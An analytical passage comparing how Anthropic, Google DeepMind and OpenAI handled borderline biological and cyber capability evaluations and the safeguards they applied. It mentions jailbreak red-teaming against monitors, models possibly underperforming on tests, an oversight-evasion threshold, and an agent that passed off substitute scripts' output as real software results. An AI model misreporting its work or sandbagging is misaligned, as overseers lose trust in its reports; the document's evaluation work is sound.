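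Other results were lower or less informative. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat human experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic considered the marking on this test unreliable. On a set of virology troubleshooting questions, all three models scored above the experts' average of 22.1%, which Anthropic had set as the threshold. Anthropic called this test saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the threshold.

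Anthropic also asked biosecurity specialists at Deloitte to spend three days trying to get dangerous help from the models. The specialists reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a weapon. They saw some improvement with Sonnet 4, though not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. Several other outside testers said that Opus 4 performed differently in kind from any model they had tested before.

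Anthropic repeated most tests on several versions of each model as training went on. The executives who made the decision saw the highest score any version achieved, which guards against the possibility that the final version scored below its ability by chance.

Together, the results for Opus 4 seem borderline. One score was above a rule-in line, one uplift result was slightly below a rule-out line, and experts reported both serious help and serious mistakes. It would be hard to argue convincingly from these results that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

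### Why Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2

Sonnet 4 is the more awkward case because its virology scores of 0.55 and 0.635 were both above 50%, so neither ruled out that the model had reached the threshold. It also scored above the expert average on the troubleshooting questions. If the burden of proof was on Anthropic, it needed other evidence strong enough to outweigh these results.

Anthropic explained that it believed Sonnet 4 "remains below our rule-in threshold" on the virology tasks. The model was below that threshold, but to keep it at ASL-2, Anthropic had to show that it was safely below the danger level, which a score under 80% doesn't show.

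Anthropic's better reasons for keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 came from comparing models. The group using Sonnet 4 got less uplift than the group using Opus 4. Deloitte's specialists found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and its gains on the virology tasks were much smaller. Anthropic had already judged Sonnet 3.7 safe enough for ASL-2, so Sonnet 4, which was only slightly better, could stay there too.

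The weakness of that argument is that Sonnet 3.7 hadn't been a clear case either. It had scored 69.7% on an earlier version of the virology test, and Anthropic accepted at the time that this result alone could neither rule ASL-3 in nor rule it out. The company cleared the model based on other evidence, mainly the limited uplift in the trials and the critical errors in every plan. If each new model can be cleared because it is only a little more capable than the last one cleared, capabilities can grow a lot over several models without anyone showing that the latest is far below the threshold.

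The uplift trial is the strongest evidence for Sonnet 4, but it was also flawed, because participants used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic called the results initial and planned more testing, though it didn't expect its conclusion to change. The flaw probably wasn't large enough to matter, because the released version would have had to raise the group's average from 42% to 70% to reach an uplift of 2.8, more than Opus 4 achieved.

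The decision to leave Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 was probably right, but Anthropic explained it less carefully than the decision about Opus 4. In its report on the new safeguards, Anthropic said that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach" the thresholds of concern. That is hard to reconcile with two scores in a range that Anthropic had set aside for models it couldn't classify. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of three leading developers, makes the same complaint about the industry, that companies report strong results, especially in biology, and usually don't explain why those results indicate safety.

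Anthropic's decisions also imply a working limit that it never published. On the updated rubric, it cleared models with uplifts of 1.53 and 1.70 and declined to clear one at 2.53, so its limit in this trial was somewhere between 1.70 and 2.53, not at 2.8. Adding a margin for noise was sensible, but a developer that picks the margin after seeing the scores can pick one to suit the decision it prefers. Here, the unstated margin made Anthropic more cautious.

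### How much the tests could show

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests of eight AI companies and concluded that the tests didn't provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. Models had scored almost perfectly on most of the public question sets, which often had little to do with real laboratory work. In one set, testers insert an error into a published protocol and ask the model to find it, though an actual attacker could look up the correct version.

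They rated the virology troubleshooting questions more highly, because these were designed to depend on practical experience that isn't available online. They also disagreed with Anthropic's view that this test was saturated. The best score by any model at the time was 43.8%, so models still had a lot of room to improve even though they had overtaken the experts.

For most of the remaining tests, including the acquisition trial, outsiders had to take Anthropic's word. The company hadn't published the grading rubric. Ho and Berg accepted that some secrecy was justified, since a detailed rubric might help an attacker, but Anthropic had also left out the range of possible scores, which wouldn't help anyone build a weapon. Ho and Berg were also concerned that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, because finding a danger means accepting more restrictions.

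People who doubt that language models add much to the danger tend to point out that making a virus takes manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg agreed that written tests barely address either obstacle. But they weren't convinced that the obstacles were decisive, because virologists don't appear to rank manual skill far above other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories.

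Even so, they considered Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. It is consistent to think the evidence of danger is weak and still support the safeguards if the evidence of safety is also weak. Under a rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer, only the evidence of safety matters. A critic who wanted proof of danger first would have to reject that rule, perhaps arguing that vague fears can always meet such a low standard.

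In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Anthropic saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without the model. The company took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts think. If so, a model that helps people plan is more worrying, because knowing what to do is a larger part of the difficulty. With eight people and simple procedures, though, the pilot is weak evidence either way. Anthropic was helping to fund a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum.

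Most other developers had published even less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. Ho and Berg noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta hadn't given clear danger levels for their individual tests. They thought OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Opus 4, but outsiders couldn't tell how it would have done in Anthropic's trial. Outsiders could find the error in Anthropic's fivefold threshold because Anthropic had published both the threshold and the scores.

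### Whether Anthropic had lowered its own bar

Critics accepted that Anthropic had been cautious about Opus 4's abilities, but some accused it of weakening the commitments that came with ASL-3.

One complaint concerned theft by employees. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic changed a policy footnote about whom ASL-3 security did not have to stop. The footnote had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". According to Anthropic's public log, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

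Anthropic's term "sophisticated insider" is misleading, because it covers anyone who has standing access to systems that process the model's weights or can request temporary access, even an employee with no special skill at theft. Critics argued that this could describe a large share of the technical staff. They also said that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't withstand its own employees may not withstand organised crime either. The rule that a second person must approve access to the weights partly addresses this objection, since one stolen account shouldn't be enough to reach them.

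In its defence, Anthropic argued that theft accounts for little of the danger from amateurs seeking weapons. That seems plausible, because an amateur would find it much easier to try to trick the public model than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The critics replied that someone might steal the model for other reasons, such as its commercial value, and that it could then spread to anyone.

They were more suspicious of the timing. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company concluded that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. If it reached that conclusion before 14 May, its security had to meet the older, stricter standard for a time, and the late change suggested that it might not have. The critics acknowledged that there could be innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that were too costly to keep up. But they had no way to check,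 and as Perrigo observed, Anthropic itself judges whether it complies with its policy.

The other complaint concerned the first version of the policy, from September 2023, in which Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the test results that would serve as warning signs. When Opus 4 came out, critics objected that Anthropic hadn't kept this promise. The company replied that its October 2024 revision had replaced the old policy, and that the current policy defined the capabilities that would require more than ASL-3. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against those definitions before releasing it.

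Anthropic was right that the definitions existed, since the policy in force at the release set them out in words. They were less specific than the original promise, as the critics said, because the policy no longer committed the company to publish warning scores in advance. In the system card, Anthropic described its work on ASL-4 dangers as preliminary.

It was also somewhat unclear whether the old promise would have applied. The promise depended on Anthropic reaching ASL-3, and the company was using ASL-3 safeguards without saying that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold. One reader of the criticism asked whether Anthropic had broken the promise at all, because of this technicality.

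## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the Gemini models that reached them

Google DeepMind designs its tests to give a warning, which it calls an alert, before a model reaches a Critical Capability Level. After an alert, the company investigates first, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on Anthropic. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't require it to apply the safeguards for the critical level immediately, although Google has usually added some.

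### A warning timed to the next round of tests

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind has to allow for a model becoming dangerous between two rounds of tests. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) said in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the company would run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a critical level. The alert threshold is the test result at which the company thinks a model might reach that level before the next round.

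The *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains that if a model stays below the alert threshold, Google can assume that no model it develops before the next regular tests will reach the critical level. Google's tests of Gemini 2.0, for example, had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any critical level. This reasoning depends on abilities growing fairly smoothly from one model to the next. It no longer applies once a model reaches the alert threshold, and Google then has to check each new model directly.

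Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. A model that falls just short of the alert threshold could have almost six times the effective compute by the next test, so the safety buffer between the threshold and the critical level has to be at least sixfold for the warning to come in time. Anthropic's sixfold buffer and fourfold testing interval left a margin of a factor of 1.5 in the worst case. To leave the same margin, Google DeepMind would have needed a ninefold buffer, plus extra for fine-tuning.

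### How the rule changed

Version 1.0 also covered warnings that came before the safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind would either pause further development or release, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to make sure that no model reached a critical level without the right protections. The company could therefore keep training a model after a warning if better tests showed that it was still below the critical level.

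Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) introduced the term "alert threshold" and weakened both commitments. The company replaced the fixed intervals with a promise to test its strongest models "regularly" and after any exceptional jump in ability. It no longer said that it would hold a model back or take equivalent steps, only that a response plan "may involve" holding the model back if the available safeguards weren't enough. But it now required internal bodies, such as its AGI Safety Council, to approve each response plan.

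In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) tied the company's assessments to releases. The company would assess each new frontier model for its first release outside Google, and later versions if they were materially more capable. The passage on alerts no longer mentioned a hold. The new version also redefined the critical levels around expected harm. Under version 2.0, a model reached the weapons level if it could significantly help an attacker with few resources and so substantially increase the attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Under version 3.0, the help had to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest governance.

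Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), from April, was the latest version on the company's own list in July 2026. Under this version, an alert can be based on expert judgment as well as test results. The glossary describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than critical levels. A year before, Google had described them in the Gemini 2.5 Pro card as "significantly below" those levels. Google attached no figure to either phrase, so the change may only be loose drafting. If the gap did shrink, alerts now give less warning.

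### Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 also added Tracked Capability Levels, a separate set of thresholds below the critical levels, for models that could contribute to harm that is "significant" but not "severe". They differ from alerts, which signal that a model may soon reach a critical level.

Google DeepMind has set two alert thresholds. One covers models that help people with low or medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that cause significant harm. The other covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" that they would seriously undermine human control.

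Google DeepMind has firmer duties when a model reaches a tracked level than when it sets off an alert. Before the general release of a model at the tracked weapons level, the company must develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and an internal body must find that risk acceptable. It must also secure the model's weights adequately. For a critical level, the company must add a safety case, a structured argument that it has made the severe risks acceptably low. For a model at the other tracked level, the company must periodically assess the risk from misbehaviour, including when its own staff use the model for sensitive work. If it finds the risk too high, it must add protections such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

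The definition of this second tracked level is almost identical to that of a critical level in version 2.0. Google DeepMind moved it to a lower category but attached stronger rules to it than in version 3.0, when the company treated its misalignment levels as exploratory and set no conditions for accepting the risk.

The framework has no tracked level for cybersecurity, where Gemini models have most often reached an alert threshold. Under the framework, a model above the cyber alert threshold but below the critical level is considered to pose acceptable risk for release. Any extra safeguards depend on the response plan Google adopts.

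A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer welcomed tracked levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe but wanted a clearer line between significant and severe harm, the only difference between the tracked and critical weapons levels. The reviewer also found the definition of the human-control level vague and couldn't tell which tests would show that a model had reached it.

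### The cybersecurity alerts

Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the first cybersecurity alert in spring 2025. The relevant critical level, under version 2.0, was the ability to help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cut their overall cost by a factor of ten or more.

Google tested the model on challenges that required breaking into a simulated system and finding hidden information. The challenges covered skills that attackers need, such as scouting a target, building tools and avoiding detection. The March version of the model solved 6 of 8 easy challenges, 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones, which were at the level of an experienced professional. Google didn't publish the score that would trigger an alert. It concluded that the model hadn't reached the critical level because the model failed most of the hard challenges, which were the most realistic.

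Google planned to respond by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. When it updated the model in May, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests, and the model again solved 4 of 12 hard challenges. For the other dangers, Google relied on the March results, because the March version hadn't reached those alert thresholds. In August, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported another cybersecurity alert, again with 4 of 12 hard challenges solved. By then, Google had put safeguards in place.

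Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 11 out of 12 on the hard challenges. The model solved two of the 11 through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly and counted them. The report gives the Gemini 2.5 models a score of 6, not the 4 in the earlier cards, and doesn't explain the difference. The number of attempts may be part of the reason. Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded, and it made between 10 and 200 attempts at each. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts and a 98% chance in 200.

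Gemini models had solved almost all of the old test, so Google DeepMind turned to 13 harder challenges, each simulating a complete multi-stage attack. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. The company treated this as confirmation that the model was over the alert threshold but below the critical level.

"Confirmation" is a strong word for that evidence. Even if the 13 challenges were a random sample of realistic attacks, a model that failed all of them could still have a success rate of up to 21% on such attacks, at 95% confidence.

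This test also doesn't match the critical level, which concerns help to human attackers. A model that can't finish an attack alone may still do the difficult parts for someone who can manage the rest. Google had made this point about an older set of tests, which it used to rule out full automation of attacks but not help to human attackers. Gemini 3 Pro had succeeded almost every time on the hard challenges, which test individual difficult steps.

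Google DeepMind did have other evidence. With subject-matter experts, it had studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and estimated what each stage cost the attackers and how much of it AI could automate. It used this work to interpret the scores. Independent testers also found that Gemini 3 Pro still struggled with hard tasks. The conclusion may well have been right, but Google didn't say how much it thought the model would reduce the cost of an attack, which would have addressed the question most directly.

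The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, and Google was continuing its safeguards, according to Google's model card as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that analyses AI companies' documents.

An alert is supposed to mean that a model may reach the critical level before the next tests. Google's models triggered alerts in several rounds of tests, and each time Google found that the model hadn't reached the critical level. Google may have set the alert threshold very cautiously, or it may have been lenient in judging whether models had reached the critical level. Outsiders can't tell which without the alert score and the cost estimates.

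### Deep Think and the weapons alert

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, follows several lines of reasoning at once. Google gave it a full set of tests because it differed so much from the Gemini 2.5 Pro models. The model reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Google said it issued this alert mainly because of the model's general ability and experts' judgment of how much it would help an attacker. The alert didn't depend on a particular score. Eight experts from inside Google and seven from outside worked through attack scenarios, looking at what an attacker with few resources would need. They then estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web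 searches in some parts of the process. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier Gemini models on multiple-choice tests, but Google regards the knowledge these tests measure as necessary but not sufficient for causing harm.

Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, and said it needed to study the question further. In the meantime, it released the model with measures to block dangerous answers and used software to flag suspicious use for human reviewers. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch. The security around the model's weights already met the standard Google recommended for the critical level.

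These were essentially the protections the framework would have required if Google had found that the model had reached the critical level. Google said it had prepared the safety case in line with its framework, but version 2.0 required one only for critical levels that a model "has reached". Google applied the safeguards while it was still unclear whether the model had reached that level, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, but unlike Anthropic, it had no written rule that clearly required them.

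The case also shows a limit of the early-warning design. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been below the weapons alert threshold in the spring, and Google had concluded from this that models developed before the next regular tests were unlikely to reach the critical level. A few months later, it had a model that it couldn't confirm was below that level. The extra round of testing detected the increase, but no earlier alert had given Google time to prepare. Fortunately, it already had adequate security and could add the other safeguards before the release.

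By November, Google DeepMind had concluded that Deep Think hadn't reached the critical level after all. It reported this in one sentence, without the supporting evidence, and didn't make clear whether it had used the February definition of the level or the September one.

Gemini 3 Pro didn't reach the weapons alert threshold, although it beat Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA and did about as well on virology troubleshooting. Google attributed this result to the updated framework, which it considered better matched to real-world harm. Its testers had also reached a milder verdict than the experts had in August, finding that the model helped little more than a web search and mainly saved time. Outside testers found that it did little to help people with less technical training and sometimes made them do worse.

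Google DeepMind also considered early results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories. In the trial, some novices did laboratory work with help from AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had only the internet. Google DeepMind counted the trial among the evidence that hadn't shown dangerous uplift, but gave no figures.

It makes sense to define the level by harm, because a model can know a lot about weapons without making an attack much more likely. But a company that redefines a level and then finds its next model below the alert threshold should show how both models score under both definitions. Otherwise outsiders can't separate the effect of the new definition from a real difference between the models. The new definition mattered less than it might have, because Google kept its weapons safeguards in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

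### Gemini 4 and restricted release

On 30 September 2026, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reported that Google was withholding its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

Restricting access is another way to handle a borderline result. Under version 3.1, Google DeepMind can skip the full assessment for a small release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if it assumes the model has reached a critical level and still finds the risk acceptable.

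Google did carry out full assessments for Argon. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses weapons separately against the critical and tracked levels, but cybersecurity only against the critical level. Google also reported that AI wasn't significantly accelerating its AI research from end to end, though it was automating some parts with humans still involved. The framework lets Google use its own rate of progress as evidence about this danger, on the reasoning that no outside group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does.

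Google introduced another model on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as the company's strongest and highlights its state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. A tracked level for cybersecurity would be useful because Google is now promoting these abilities but has no formal step between an alert and the critical level for them.

### Looking harder or acting at once

An alert obliges Google to investigate and plan. Under a further rule in the November 2025 report, if Google DeepMind can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it labels the model to reflect this and will "mitigate accordingly". This precautionary default fits what the company had done with Deep Think, but it doesn't appear in the passages on alerts and acceptable risk in version 3.1, which came out five months later.

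Even with this rule, Google asks less of itself than Anthropic did in 2025. If Google can prove that a model is just below a critical level, it doesn't have to apply the safeguards. Anthropic would have had to apply them, because its policy required a model to be "sufficiently far" below the threshold. Google does include a safety margin for uncertainty when it decides whether a model may have reached a level, but it hasn't said how large that margin is.

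There is a good argument for investigating an alert before applying the full safeguards. A warning is useful only if it comes early, and an early warning will often concern a model that isn't dangerous yet. If Google had to apply the full safeguards after every alert, it would have a reason to set its alert thresholds higher, and the warnings would come later. The expected-cost rule also supports further testing when the result could change the decision.

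But an investigation takes time, and people may be using the model while it goes on. Google did not conclude that Deep Think was below the critical level until after the model's release. If Google had released it without safeguards and later found that it had reached that level, the public would have been exposed to the risk in the meantime. A duty like Anthropic's covers this period automatically, while protection under Google's framework depends on what the company puts in its response plan.

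Google DeepMind also decides case by case which safeguards would make the risk acceptable, whereas Anthropic had a fixed standard, ASL-3. Google DeepMind can consider whether another company has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, because its own release would then add less danger. If every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard for the rest, even if each release did add less danger.

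### What outsiders can check

Outsiders need to see how Google reached its decisions after an alert, because so much depends on its judgment. Ho and Berg had already noted that Google DeepMind gave no clear danger levels for its individual tests. Google also did not publish the scores that would trigger its cybersecurity and weapons alerts.

The GovAI reviewer criticised the process as well. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says that it may involve outside experts "as needed", but not when it would do so or what information they would receive. It also doesn't say who can block a release or what happens when its own teams disagree. Version 2.0 named the councils that might approve a response plan, but version 3.1 refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

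Some of the reporting also came late. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google said it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and the next would follow after the 2.5 series became generally available. People could use preview versions of a model that had reached the cybersecurity alert threshold before the full report came out. When Google released Deep Think, it had only interim results from the independent groups testing the model for weapons and cybersecurity risks.

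Google has given some reasons for this. It said in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card that it prioritized sharing its safety results promptly and was still improving its evaluations. For Deep Think, it withheld the details of its weapons scenarios to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to keep the scenarios secret, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't publish the number of cybersecurity challenges a model must solve to set off an alert.

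## ChatGPT agent: OpenAI's first precautionary High rating

On 17 July 2025, eight weeks after Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating for those dangers. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for High in biology, and called its decision precautionary. Unlike Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's framework did not require stricter safeguards in such a case.

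### What the framework requires when evidence is unclear

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework (April 2025), OpenAI defines a High capability as one that significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and a Critical capability as one that opens a new route with no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives people with a basic technical background enough help to create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021, so it can't call a new model harmless just because last year's models were nearly as useful.

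OpenAI first puts each model through automated tests with indicative thresholds. If the results leave doubt, it can order a "deep dive", which might involve expert testers, outside evaluators or laboratory studies. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group chooses between "crossed", "not crossed" and further study. It bases its finding on "holistic judgment", which includes how far it trusts the tests.

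One passage comes close to limiting that judgment, by saying that the group may reach a finding of "not crossed" if the automated tests stayed below their indicative thresholds. Read strictly, this means that a model scoring above them must either get the rating or undergo further study, which OpenAI calls a deep dive. But OpenAI writes that the group's decision "can include" the three options, so there may be others. The framework also sets no deadline for a deep dive and doesn't make clear which safeguards apply during one.

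OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding, but it requires them to be in place before release only when a model reaches High. It comes closest to a precautionary default with models that might deliberately do badly on tests. One response it lists is to assume a conservative upper bound on what such a model can do.

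A borderline model therefore requires a judgment call, and the chief executive or someone the chief executive names makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, can reject their recommendations and can decide without them. A board committee can review the leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The 2023 version was no stricter on this point, since OpenAI promised suitable security for any model that "has" a high or critical level of risk before safeguards. In both versions, the duty applies only to a model that has reached the specified level, not to one that might have. Version 2 dropped the "low" and "medium" levels, which OpenAI said it hadn't used in carrying out the policy. As the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the new version also doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests,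 so outsiders couldn't tell from it which scores would count as a warning.

### A rating announced in advance

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, said that the company expected upcoming models to reach High, though current models such as o3 were still below it. OpenAI admitted that its assessments relied on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, but considered it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding which safeguards were enough. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes an OpenAI representative saying the company needed "near perfection" in stopping such misuse.

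OpenAI had already put early versions of the safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used them to fix problems in its human review process. Like Anthropic before Opus 4, it had done much of the work before it had to make the decision, so being cautious was easier.

### What the biology tests showed

On most of OpenAI's own tests, the agent did about as well as o3. It scored no higher than earlier models on 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, though all the models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model scored above 63%, the score of a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile. None beat 80%, the score from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

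The agent scored highest of all the models on 108 questions about fixing errors in published laboratory protocols, but fell short of the median expert's 42%. OpenAI had earlier reported 43% for o3 with web browsing on this test, but that figure dropped when OpenAI did more to remove cases where the model could look up the answer. A web-browsing agent is hard to test because a high score may show only that it found the answer online.

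SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risks, found a clearer difference. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version of the agent and judged it roughly equal to o3, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent correctly answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind, while o3 averaged 1.5. A model no better than o3 would get four or more right about 5% of the time. But SecureBio had picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any model with different strengths.

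Other results from SecureBio were mixed. The agent designed DNA fragments almost perfectly and partly succeeded at a paper exercise in getting around a control to obtain a pathogen. When it couldn't install a piece of biological design software, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the software's. During two of the knowledge tests, the agent apparently began answering after about 15 seconds of thought instead of doing long research, and it scored below o3. Those scores probably understate what the agent could do, and better prompting by the testers might not have helped.

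OpenAI also asked seven biosecurity experts to spend three to five hours each with a helpful-only version of the agent. They rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it would most help graduate students who had laboratory experience. An inexperienced user would still need practical skills, and some of the agent's mistakes could make even a semi-experienced person lose months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a persistent novice with resources.

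None of this shows that the agent had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI didn't rely on any single score. It argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" of High, and that several small improvements could together push a model past the threshold. This addresses the weakness in Anthropic's case for keeping Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2, which depended on Sonnet 4 being only slightly better than a model Anthropic had already cleared.

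### The safeguards and how well they held

OpenAI expected an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent questioning, so it concentrated on catching long-running misuse. It trained the agent to refuse all help with weapons and to avoid detailed, usable instructions for biology that could be used for good or harm. A fast classifier checked all the agent's traffic for biology content, and a slower reasoning model examined whatever it flagged. OpenAI could also ban users and, in extreme cases, report them to the police. It offered rewards for finding universal jailbreaks and was building a scheme to give vetted researchers fuller access.

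On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning monitor caught 84% of the dangerous material, but about 35% of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms to catch more dangerous material, so some of the burden of a precautionary rating falls on legitimate biologists.

Outside testers found weaknesses in the agent before its release. The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, helped by inside information such as the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI patched all seven. FAR.AI, a research organisation, found three partial weaknesses in 40 hours and warned that relying heavily on monitoring could create a single point of failure. It still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than comparable models it had tested.

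OpenAI also tested the safeguarded product with novices. Contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology took one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax or abrin, a plant toxin. Each person took one quiz with the agent and one with only search engines and other ordinary resources. The average score on the abrin quiz was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. On the anthrax quiz, the averages were 36.9% and 37.8%, respectively.

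OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect and concluded that there wasn't one. If the groups are treated as independent, the published figures give a 95% confidence interval of −3 to +15 points for the gain on the abrin quiz. A gain of 15 points would be a third of what people scored without the agent, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate effect. No group used the agent without its safeguards, so the results don't show whether the safeguards kept the scores down or the model was of little help. Anthropic's acquisition trial used models with the safeguards removed, which made it much better evidence about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

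### Reasons, approval and doubts

Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*, reported the reasoning of Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff. Barak couldn't say for sure that the agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but thought releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so safety depends more on few people having the knowledge and laboratory skill. Without safeguards, the agent could narrow the knowledge gap by giving near-expert advice. Barak also rejected the view that models only repeat what a web search would find, saying this may have been true in 2024 but no longer was.

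The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, approved of OpenAI's decision. In *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, its consultant Teran praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for publishing so much detail. Teran's open questions were all about the safeguards: how well they would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for fuller access, and how quickly it would notice and stop a real attacker.

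*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, examined the evidence itself more critically. It accepted that the agent might be dangerous, but argued that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3 either. In April, o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI hadn't explained why such a model gave novices no meaningful help. The post also found it very unclear how OpenAI translated scores into risk, or which scores would have worried the company.

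These questions had become more pressing because OpenAI was, for the first time, arguing that a system was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked the ability to do harm. *ChatGPT Agent* expressed doubt that bans would work, since a banned user could open another account. It also said it was unclear whether OpenAI claimed to have met its own High standard for protecting the model's weights. The system card describes security only briefly and in general terms, although the framework requires that standard for a High model. A precautionary rating is worth less if outsiders can't confirm that everything it requires is in place.

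A later laboratory trial gave some support to the view that the risk was overstated. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports on 153 novices who attempted tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. According to the trial team's summary, Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the novices had eight weeks, and half could use AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as the internet. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone.

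Those percentages correspond to about four and five people. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly 9 points worse with AI to 6 points better, so AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The group with AI also tended to get further on the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence that the models of the time didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence about whether they helped the few who might succeed, who matter most for this threshold. The trial also ran until August, too late to inform OpenAI's decision in July.

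### What became of the rating

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and also rated it High. It was even more open this time that the rating was precautionary. It still had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold, and still described it as on the cusp. It gave the rating mainly to prepare the organisation for later updates that might be more capable. SecureBio found GPT-5's reasoning version about as capable as o3. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on SecureBio's virology test and o3 scored 42.0%. OpenAI had released o3 as below High, so the different ratings reflect a change in OpenAI's caution more than a change in ability.

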